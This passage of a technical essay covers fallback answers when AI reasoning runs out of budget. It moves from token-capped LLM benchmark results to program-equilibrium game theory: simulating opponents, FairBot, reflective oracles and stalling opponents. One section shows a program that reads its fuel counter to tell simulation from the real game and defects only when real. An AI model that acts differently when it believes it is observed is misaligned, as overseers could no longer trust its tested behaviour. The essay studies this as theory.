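| 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 37.4% | 32% |

The 17% figure follows from the formula, since every run that finished within 256 tokens was correct. At 512 tokens, 99% of finished runs were correct, close to the random-answer model's assumption that finished work is always right. But interrupted runs did far better than chance, and their accuracy rose when the cap doubled, although the problems still unfinished at 512 tokens were those that needed the longest working. The fallback therefore used information from the unfinished computation.

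In some runs, that information may have been a complete solution. A model often reaches an answer and then checks it, and a run that the cap interrupts during the check counts as unfinished. The same difficulty arose with people who had made a decision but had not yet pressed a key. So an accuracy of 32% does not show that an incomplete derivation gives a model partial information about the answer.

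Nie and colleagues tested a better fallback on 106 harder problems from MATH-500, all of which the model had failed to finish within 512 tokens with reasoning off. They gave the model 1,024 tokens with reasoning on, and the cap interrupted every run. Extracting an answer from the truncated text gave 10.4% accuracy. Passing the unfinished working to the model with reasoning off, and allowing up to 256 more tokens for an answer, raised accuracy to 35.8%. Up to three rounds of this, each using the previous answer as a hint, raised it to 42.5%. The extra tokens may account for part of the gain, but the model had already failed to finish these problems with 512 tokens and no earlier working.

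All these tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable next token. A second run on the same question would therefore give the same forced answer, barring small numerical differences between computers. This makes the forced answer more like a default than a random draw, except that it depends on the question.

### When it is better not to start

The GSM8K results also show how much accuracy a model can lose by starting reasoning it cannot finish. With a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B was right 93.1% of the time with reasoning off and 56.9% with it on. The direct answers still used some computation, since they averaged 152 tokens and could include brief working. Even so, an agent that knows its budget is 512 tokens should answer directly, just as an agent that knows it cannot finish a one-shot computation should not begin it.

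On GSM8K, reasoning caught up with direct answering only at a cap of 2,048 tokens. On the harder MATH-500, reasoning scored 54.8% at 2,048 tokens, against 68.4% for direct answering, and 71.0% against 68.6% at 4,096 tokens. Forced answers narrowed the gap. In one procedure, the model first tried to answer directly, then reasoned about the problems it had not finished. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, this procedure scored 55.0% without a forced answer and 67.2% with one, close to the 68.4% for direct answering alone.

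Larger models can do worse under the same token cap because they write longer reasoning. With reasoning on and a cap of 512 tokens, a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 18.4% on GSM8K, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.9%. The larger model finished only 0.7% of its runs. With reasoning off, it scored 95.5%. Anyone who compared the two models only with reasoning on and under this cap would mistake a difference in the length of their reasoning for a difference in ability.

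Training can also change how good a model's answers are when its reasoning is cut short. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains models to give good answers at many different budgets, which makes them more like anytime algorithms. These models did better than models trained with GRPO, a standard method, at every thinking budget tested. The version that gave all budgets equal weight in training did best when the budget was small. Measurements of forced answers from one model may therefore not apply to a model trained differently.

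More thinking can also lower accuracy. *ThinkBit* also reports forced answers from compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B. A 0.52-gigabyte version solved 45.8% of MATH-500 with about 4,000 tokens of thinking but only 37.2% with 16,000, which is 43 fewer problems. The random-answer model cannot produce such a drop if finished runs are always correct. A likely explanation is that the compressed model sometimes loses a correct answer when it keeps thinking, but accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this.

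### Why multiple-choice tests can reveal guessing

If a model gets none of its interrupted problems right on an open-answer test, it may have guessed at random, given wrong answers for some other reason, or given no answers, since all three can produce a score of zero. A four-option test is more informative because random guesses are right a quarter of the time. Accuracy well above 25% on the interrupted problems shows that the model had useful information, while accuracy well below 25% shows that something misled it or that some answers are missing. Accuracy near 25% is consistent with guessing, but also with always choosing option A if the correct answers are evenly spread.

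The test needs enough interrupted questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 very hard science questions with four options each. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives its chance level as 25%. If a token cap interrupted 100 of the questions, a random guesser would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. An experimenter would need about 34 correct answers to rule out luck with any confidence.

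*ThinkBench* (2025) reports that a small model from Meta scored below 25% on GPQA Diamond, and attributes this to random guessing. The score is weak evidence of guessing, because defaulting to one option or giving a few unreadable answers could also produce it. Distinguishing these cases would require checking which options the model chose and whether it chose them again on a second run.

Budget curves on multiple-choice tests look much like those for mathematics. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for MMMU, a test of mostly multiple-choice, college-level questions with images.

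| Thinking budget in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (reasoning off) | 68.9% |
| 1,024 | 61.6% |
| 2,000 | 67.7% |
| 4,000 | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 75.2% |
| 16,000 | 76.0% |

With the smallest thinking budget, 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 61.6%. This is far above chance, which is roughly a quarter, but about seven points worse than not reasoning. Some runs will have finished within the budget, so 61.6% is an average over finished and interrupted runs. If the finished runs were more accurate, the interrupted ones must have scored lower than 61.6%.

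Scoring rules can hide the difference between a wrong answer and a missing one. *The Metanym Game* (2026) first ran GPQA Diamond with an output cap of 2,048 tokens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of the 198 questions right, but 103 of its responses contained no readable answer and counted as wrong. Its score was therefore 41%, although it was right on 86% of the questions it answered. When the researchers raised the cap to 8,192 tokens and asked the unanswered questions again, only 13 responses remained unreadable, so the output limit had caused most of the missing answers.

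*D-COT* (2026) uses a scoring rule that amounts to replacing missing answers with random guesses. When it tested Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond, 30.9% of responses had no readable answer. It reports a raw score of 43.0% and an adjusted score of 50.8%, which credits each missing answer with a quarter of a point. The same rule would have raised Gemini's score from 41% to 54%. The adjustment is fairer to a model that gives no answer when other models guess, but it gives a long unfinished derivation no more credit than a blind guess.

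### A forced answer from the best unfinished branch

A program that keeps several lines of reasoning can choose which one to answer from. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program for questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. It builds a tree in which each branch is a different sequence of thoughts and searches. After every step, the language model rates how much progress was made.

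If the program has no answer when its searches run out or its tokens are nearly gone, it picks the highest-rated unfinished branch. It then prompts the model to answer from the evidence on that branch.

The budget also determines how the program chooses the next branch to extend. If r is the fraction of the budget that remains, the program chooses a branch rated V with probability proportional to V^(1/r). With the full budget, it is twice as likely to choose a branch rated 0.8 as one rated 0.4. With a quarter of the budget left, it is 16 times as likely. Since V^(1/r) equals exp((1/r) · log V), this is the Boltzmann model with log V as the value and 1/r as the sensitivity. The program's choices become less random as its budget runs out, which is the opposite of what the random-answer model assumes.

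Limited to five searches and 2,000 tokens per question, this program with gpt-oss-20b matched the correct answer exactly on 33.8% of questions, averaged over four question sets. A program that spent the same budget on independent attempts and took a majority vote scored 19.4%, and needed four times the budget to reach 33.4%.

Li and colleagues also tested the program with parts removed, on a budget of ten searches. When it chose branches uniformly at random, it scored 21.5%, compared with 26.8% for independent attempts, so uniform randomness harmed the search. Ratings raised the program's score to 30.9%, and the rule that depends on the budget raised it to 38.8%. These comparisons do not isolate how much the forced answer contributed.

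### One budget for six problems

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at once with one shared budget, whereas the tests described so far gave each question its own. Each contest contained three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, in random order. The contests covered mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model used when it had no limit. It counted tokens in the version where models could only write, and actions in the version where they could run code.

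The researchers also ran each problem separately at several budgets, five times at each. From these results, they calculated the expected number of problems the model would solve if someone who already knew the results divided the budget optimally. This ideal division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 combinations of model, domain, budget and setting, and tied in the other.

For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.34 mathematics problems out of six when it had 20% of its usual tokens, compared with 3.94 under the ideal division. The true gap is probably smaller, because with only five runs at each budget, some problems look easier than they are, and the ideal division will tend to favour those. A better comparison is with an equal split, which needs no knowledge of the problems. With the larger token budget, an equal split did better than the model's own division for three of the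 six models according to the paper's summary, or four according to its main text. But this comparison also favours the equal split, because a problem counts as solved if any successful separate run would have fitted into a sixth of the budget.

Models tended to spend tokens on problems in the order they appeared. When budgets were tight, the first of six problems took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, depending on the model, while an equal share would be 16.7%. Every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. The longer prompt does not seem to be the main cause of the lower accuracy. When two of the models had a generous budget and saw all six problems but had to solve only one, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

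When applying the random-answer model to a set of questions, it matters whether they share a token budget. If each question has its own budget, whether the language model runs out depends only on how long that question takes. With a shared budget, it also depends on the order of the questions, so the same question may be finished when it comes first and never started when it comes last.

Wang and colleagues examined why models that could run code failed on problems that the ideal division of the budget would have allotted actions to. With tight budgets, four of the six models failed most often because they had used their actions on other problems. With looser budgets, four models most often stopped after partial progress on a problem they had solved when given it alone, even though the step budget did not force them to stop.

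One rule required the agent to look at all six problems before taking a second action on any of them. With a tight budget, this raised the average number of programming problems DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved from 2.60 to 4.10, and two other models also improved at programming. Results in mathematics and the puzzles were mixed. The researchers think that running a program quickly gives evidence of whether more work will help, while a brief look at a mathematics problem does not.

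### Do errors become more random as reasoning lengthens?

An agent that answers at random gives different wrong answers on different runs of the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. They generally ran models at least 30 times on each question and split the error into bias, the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance, the spread of single answers around that average. They then measured the share of the total error that comes from variance, which is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time.

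In one of the versions they used, variance accounts for exactly half of a random guesser's error. This version represents an answer to a four-option question as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The guesser's average answer is 1/4 for every option. The squared distance from this average to the correct answer is (3/4)² + 3 · (1/4)² = 3/4, and the average squared distance from single guesses to the average is also 3/4. These two parts of the error are equal for any number of options. For an agent that always falls back on the same default answer, variance accounts for none of the error, because the answer never changes.

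A random-answer agent with a deterministic program errs only when it guesses, so variance should account for half of its error on both easy and hard questions. Hägele and colleagues instead found that variance's share of language models' error rose with the length of the reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. This may be partly because harder questions take longer. But the share was also higher in longer runs on the same question, even though those runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

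The comparison with one half is only a rough guide, because in the multiple-choice tests the leading commercial models gave a probability for each option. If an agent answered "25% each" on every run, its answers would have no variance, but it would have no more information about the correct answer than an agent that picked an option at random.

Errors became more variable when a model happened to reason for longer, but a larger budget slightly reduced the share of error due to variance for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced this share much more, because an average of E answers has 1/E of the variance of a single answer and the same bias.

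*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models eight times on each problem in five tests, with reasoning on and off, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would be identical. Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons. The table shows the smaller model's results on the two multiple-choice tests, next to the figures for an agent that picks uniformly at random among the wrong options.

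| Test | Options | Uniform guessing | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The language model's errors were far from uniform in both modes. Each run could use up to 32,768 tokens, so many of the errors probably came from reasoning that finished but reached a wrong answer. The random-answer model does not allow for such errors.

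The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a model gives the correct answer on 70% of runs and the same wrong answer on the other 30%. Its wrong answers always match, but by the calculation above, variance makes up 70% of the error because the model switches between right and wrong. Longer reasoning can make this switching more common while the wrong answers stay concentrated on one or two options.

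The concentration of errors matters when someone runs a model several times and takes a majority vote. If the model is right on 40% of runs and its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, each wrong option gets 20% of the votes and the correct answer usually wins. If the other 60% of runs all give the same wrong option, that option usually wins, and more runs make this more likely.

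## When other agents can predict the fallback

So far, only an imagined examiner has adapted to an agent's fallback. In a game, every other player may have a reason to adapt to it, because each player's best move depends on what the others will do. Such games are easy to study when the players are computer programs, because one program can read another's code, including the line that sets the fallback.

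### Games between programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 unit if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who choose independently both defect and get 1 each.

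Now suppose each player submits a program to choose for them, and each program receives the other's code as input. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the simplest cooperative example to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee. The program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. A player who submits a different program instead gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects.

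Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that programs of this kind can support roughly any outcome that players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the payoff they could secure if all the others tried to minimise it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1.

But these equilibria are fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. An extra comment in one program's code has the same effect. Later researchers therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written.

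### Simulation with a fuel limit

A program can choose its move by running the other program and copying its move. If both programs do this, program A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither ever answers. A fuel counter prevents the endless loop. Suppose both programs start with N units of fuel. A program that has fuel left simulates the other with one unit less and copies its move. A program with no fuel outputs a base move, which is its fallback. This chain of simulations has the same structure as level-k reasoning, which also stops after a fixed number of steps at a player who does not reason about the others.

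Each simulation passes its result up the chain unchanged, so the base move decides the whole game.

| Base move | Result | Average payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Both defect | 1 |
| Fair coin, tossed separately in each chain | All four outcomes equally likely | 2.25 |
| Cooperate | Both cooperate | 3 |

The figure for the coin is the average of 3, 5, 0 and 1. If both chains used the same coin toss, the programs would always make the same move, and the average would fall to 2.

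If the players choose different base moves, the result depends on whether N is odd or even. Suppose A's base is "cooperate" and B's is "defect". If N is even, each chain ends at the program that started it, so A cooperates, B defects, and B gets 5. If N is odd, each chain ends at the other program, and A gets 5.

The base moves "defect" and "fair coin" do not give an equilibrium. Against either, a player could get 3 by submitting a program that always cooperates, because the other program would simulate it and copy its move. The base move "cooperate" fails too, because a player could submit a program that reads its own fuel counter, defects if it has all N units, and cooperates if it has fewer. The simulating program runs it with N − 1 units and copies the resulting move, which is to cooperate. In the real game the submitted program has N units, so it defects and gets 5, while the simulating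 program gets 0.

This trick works whatever the base move is, because the chain never reaches the base. Its weakness is that a program can use the counter to tell whether it is in the real game or a simulation.

A similar problem arises when people play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. Defecting in the last round is safe, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Pass show that a penalty for memory can restore cooperation. Their players can use tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Only a player who remembers the round number can do better against it, by defecting in the last round. If the penalty for remembering is at least as large as the gain from that defection, tit for tat is an equilibrium. This result requires at least three rounds, with each round counting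 for less than the one before but more than half as much.

### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removes the counter. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. He compares this to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, except that here the earlier rounds are simulated.

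Two copies of this program always cooperate with each other. At each level, the chain stops with probability ε, and wherever it stops, it returns "cooperate" to the level above. With ε = 0.05, a chain has 20 levels on average, and the probability that it goes beyond 100 levels is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

The random-answer model fixes how long an agent computes and randomises its answer, whereas Oesterheld's program stops at a random moment and always gives the same answer when it stops. This protects it from the trick with the fuel counter, since every copy receives the same inputs and cannot detect whether it is in a simulation. If a program could read a clock or count the levels of simulation above it, the trick would work again.

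The program is stable only if ε is small enough. Let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates against it. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's average payoff is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

If ε is at most 1/3, the opponent gets its highest payoff, 3, by always cooperating (p = 1). With ε = 0.4, it could get slightly more than 3 by cooperating five times in six. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs, and it rises to 2/3 in Oesterheld's version, where a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Every chain still ends if only one of the two programs has a positive ε.

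A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but increases its running time.

| ε | Average levels | Runs that pass 100 levels | Payoff of an opponent that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 1.20 |
| 0.20 | 5 | under 0.01% | 1.80 |

An agent with a fixed step budget would still need a fallback for the longest runs, but the fallback would rarely matter. With ε = 0.05 and a cut-off after 100 levels, two programs that defect at the cut-off would each get 2.994 on average.

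The post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the program in a few lines of Python and lists its potentially long running time as a weakness. In *49*, an episode of an AI safety research podcast, Filan (2026) raised the same objection with Oesterheld, who agreed that much of the computation is wasted. He suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the number of levels directly from its probability distribution. Two copies of this program cooperate at any depth, so for them the compiler wouldn't need to draw a number at all.

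The method stops working with three or more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain that if a program simulates two others instead of one, the number of simulations grows at each level. If each program stops with probability ε = 0.05 and otherwise simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. This makes an average of about 600 simulations at the tenth level, and only about 5% of runs ever finish.

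The remedy is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and uses the count as its depth. To simulate the others at a smaller depth, it passes on the list with some numbers removed from the front. No chain of simulations can then be longer than the original depth, so every run ends, though it may take a long time. With three players and a depth of ten, the procedure runs programs about a million times unless it stores earlier results.

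With the shared list, Cooper and colleagues can support nearly all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, as well as outcomes in which players coordinate their random moves. They prove that without shared randomness, no programs based on simulation can support all of Tennenholtz's outcomes.

### Searching for a proof

A program can also predict another by proving something about its code. Critch describes FairBot, a program that searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects if the search fails.

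When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted that both would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Each copy appears to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, so it seems that both searches should run out and both programs should defect, as the simulating programs did when their base move was "defect".

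The reason is a theorem of logic that Martin Löb proved in 1955. It states that any proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P itself. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof of P exists, the search will find it and FairBot will cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

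However, Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, and FairBot reads only proofs of up to k characters. Critch's main result is a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

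The theorem requires f(k) to grow fast enough because part of the argument uses proofs that other proofs exist, and these can be longer than the originals. Critch writes ℰ(n) for the length to which a proof of n characters can expand in this way, and f(k) must eventually outgrow ℰ applied to any constant multiple of log k. He expects ℰ(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, so f(k) would only have to grow faster than log k, as it does for FairBot, where f(k) is k.

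A second theorem covers pairs of different programs. It applies to any program that always cooperates if there is a proof, within its length limit, that the other program will cooperate. The limit must include an allowance that grows fast enough with the length of the other program's code. Any two such programs cooperate if both their limits, which can differ, are above some threshold. Critch proves that the threshold exists but doesn't calculate it.

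When the copies of FairBot cooperate, neither uses its fallback, because both find a proof before their searches run out. The fallback still protects FairBot from being exploited. If the other program will defect, there is no proof that it will cooperate (assuming the system proves only true statements), so FairBot also defects and gets 1. Oesterheld's program with ε = 0.05 gets 0.95 on average against an opponent that always defects.

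What a program tries to prove matters more than its fallback. Oesterheld explained to Filan that swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" leaves the logic unchanged. So a program that defects if it finds a proof that the other program will defect, and otherwise cooperates, would defect against its copy, even though its fallback is to cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues had already studied a family of such programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), with no limit on the length of proofs. In 2021 they added a note that bounded versions of their results had yet to be proved. Critch's theorem covers programs like FairBot, but the family also includes more complicated ones. PrudentBot, for example, defects against programs that always cooperate, whereas FairBot and Oesterheld's program cooperate with them. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other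 program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector.

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with each other. Suppose FairBot plays against his ε program. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε program, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. If it is provable that the ε program cooperates, FairBot cooperates too. So if the ε program's cooperation is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem then implies that both programs cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small change before it will cooperate with the ε program, because the ε program sometimes cooperates even with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot has to accept proof that the other program would defect against such a defector with high probability, and for ε = 0.05 the required probability can be at most 95%. The note mostly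 sets aside limits on proof length.

In practice, finding a proof may be much harder than running a simulation. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network. It may be impossible to prove anything about the network's output, but a simulating program can still run the network.

### Random answers that have to be consistent

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed another way to deal with programs that predict one another. Their reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above a given value p.

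- If the probability of a 1 is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
- In all other cases, the oracle may answer at random.

The last group includes some programs that never halt, and programs that output 1 with probability exactly p. The oracle's random answers resemble a random fallback for questions that no computation can settle. But their distribution cannot be chosen arbitrarily, because the programs the oracle is asked about may depend on its answers.

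For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 0.9, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so yes would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so no would be wrong. If it answered yes half the time, the program would output 1 half the time, which is below 0.9, so the oracle should always have answered no. The only consistent solution is to answer yes 10% of the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.9, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to randomise.

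Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle exists whose answers are consistent for all programs at once. They also showed that players who use it to maximise their expected payoffs will play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose one player hides on the left or the right and another searches one side. The searcher gains 2 units for finding the hider on the left and 1 on the right, and the hider loses the same amount. In equilibrium, each player goes left a third of the time, and tossing a fair coin would be a mistake for either. If the hider did so, the searcher could always look on the left and gain 1 unit per game on average instead of two thirds.

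The oracle alone does not make programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If two programs each use it to match the other's probability of cooperating, any shared probability is consistent, including zero. But if each cooperates unconditionally with probability ε > 0 and otherwise matches the other, the shared probability c must satisfy c = ε + (1 − ε)c, so c = 1.

No computer program can act as a reflective oracle, so bounded agents cannot use one. It is still a useful standard for judging a random fallback in a game. The probabilities have to fit the payoffs and the other players' strategies, whereas the random-answer model sets them to 1/k in advance.

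### When randomness has a price

Some games have no equilibrium unless players randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3, because an opponent can exploit a player who favours one move. Halpern and Pass ask what happens if randomising takes more effort than playing a fixed move. In their example, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A program that always plays the same move has a penalty of 1, and a program that randomises has a penalty of 2.

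This game has no equilibrium. Against an opponent who randomises uniformly, every move does equally well, so a player who always plays rock does as well as one who randomises and has a penalty one unit smaller. The Bayesian argument against randomising extends this to any opponent, since some fixed move does at least as well as a random one and has a smaller penalty. So neither player would randomise in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one could do better by switching. The same is true for any extra penalty on randomness, however small.

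Exact uniform randomness can also be impossible within a step budget. A program that tosses at most T fair coins can produce only probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/2^T, so it cannot choose each move in rock-paper-scissors with probability exactly 1/3. Halpern and Pass suggest tossing two coins at a time, playing rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, scissors after tails then heads, and tossing again after two tails. This gives each move a probability of exactly 1/3 if the program may keep tossing indefinitely. If it must stop after five pairs, and plays rock when all five come up two tails, an opponent who always plays paper gains an average of about a thousandth of a unit per game.

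A bounded agent that guesses by tossing coins cannot always give an exactly uniform random answer. Two tosses are enough for four options, but no fixed number is enough for ten digits. The error is far too small to matter on an exam, but Halpern and Pass show that in rock-paper-scissors this kind of error rules out an exact equilibrium, even if the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty. An approximate equilibrium still exists, in which neither player can gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies.

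Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium exists if players are not penalised for randomising. Their theorem covers games in which players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs or any computable random mixture of them. The players' private information must take finitely many forms, and the payoffs and probabilities must be computable.

A plain limit on steps doesn't avoid the problem, even though it doesn't penalise computation below the limit. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018) show this in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, using a game in which Alice and Bob each have at most T steps and generating a random bit takes at least one. Each first outputs a bit. Alice wins 1 unit if the bits match, and Bob wins 1 if they differ. They then use their remaining steps to print as many characters as they can, and whoever prints more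 wins another unit.

With T = 10, a player who outputs a fixed bit has nine steps left for printing, while a player who generates a random bit first has at most eight. A player who randomises can therefore switch to the best fixed bit without doing worse in the first part, and use the saved step to print another character. If neither player randomises, one of them is certain to lose the first part and would do better to output the other bit. So no pair of programs is stable, even if program size is also limited so that there are only finitely many programs.

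An agent that has used all its steps on a question has none left for a random draw, so a designer who wants a random fallback must reserve some. The definition of the random-answer model does not count these steps.

An agent can use fewer random bits by running a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random string, called a seed, into a much longer one. Observers with limited computing power can guess each next bit with a probability only slightly above one half. Halpern and Pass use this idea to explain why professional tennis players don't serve to the left and right in a truly random order. The players switch sides too often, but this may be good enough if finding the pattern would take the receiver too much effort. In a simplified model, Halpern and Pass prove that it is an equilibrium for the server to use a pseudorandom generator and for the receiver not to try to guess. The proof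 assumes that good generators exist, which follows from unproven but widely believed conjectures such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

A pseudorandom fallback protects an agent only against opponents who lack the computing power or the information to predict it. If the seed is in the program's code and opponents can read the code, they can calculate every "random" answer in advance. The program should therefore draw its seed after opponents have read the code.

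### Opponents who make an agent run out of steps

An opponent who chooses the questions can make sure that the agent cannot finish any of them. This may take very little computation, because some problems are much easier to create than to solve. A computer can multiply two 1,000-bit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no known method could factor the product in a reasonable time on existing computers.

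Halpern and colleagues use such problems to create an arms race. Two players each receive a series of increasingly hard puzzles, and whoever solves more wins. The players' programs may run for any length of time that is polynomial in the size of the game. The paper proves that if sufficiently hard puzzles exist, the game has no equilibrium, because a player can always win by switching to a program that runs longer. The same holds when the players make up the puzzles and send them to each other.

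In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can make its opponent run out of steps by being slow. Suppose an agent simulates the other program and copies its move, and both have the same step budget. The other program counts until its budget is almost gone and then defects. Simulating it takes at least as many steps as running it, so the agent runs out of steps and uses its fallback.

| Agent's fallback | Average payoff of the slow defector | Average payoff of the agent |
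|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 3 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |

If the fallback is to cooperate with probability c, the slow defector gets 1 + 4c on average. An honest program that cooperates quickly gets 3, so stalling is worse than cooperating only if c is less than 1/2. If the fallback is a fair coin flip, both programs average 3.

Defecting is the safest fallback here, but it also penalises programs that are slow for non-strategic reasons. If two programs would both have cooperated given more time, they each get 1 instead of 3.

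Theorists usually rule out stalling by assumption. Oesterheld assumes either that every program halts or that one which doesn't halt makes some default move, such as "defect". Cooper and colleagues restrict which programs players may submit, to stop players from deliberately submitting ones that don't halt. Tournaments need an explicit rule against stalling. In one that Filan took part in, the organisers disqualified any program that ran for too long. A program that simulates a slow opponent could itself be disqualified under such a rule.

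Filan also found that when programs had too few steps to analyse each other properly, simple checks of the other program's text were better than nothing. These checks are informed guesses, and opponents who know about them can exploit them. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, in about 2014, where some programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thought the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

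Guessing from base rates is just as vulnerable. In the primality game, "composite" was a profitable default when the 10,000-bit numbers were random. An opponent who chooses the numbers can send a prime every time, and the player would lose $1,000 on each. Giving up is safe whatever number the opponent sends.

A predictable fallback helps when the players want the same thing. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and have no time to work out what the other will do. They pass safely every time if both always swerve to their own left, but collide half the time if each tosses a coin to choose a direction. Random choice fails more often when there are more options. Two friends who get separated and each pick one of ten meeting places at random will meet only one time in ten.

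Players can coordinate on a random choice if they all see the same draw. Cooper and colleagues propose a remedy of this kind for games with three or more players. The drivers, for example, could both follow a traffic light that picks a side at random. But in rock-paper-scissors, a random draw is useless if the opponent can see it before moving. A designer who gives an agent a random fallback must therefore also decide who can see the random bits, and when.
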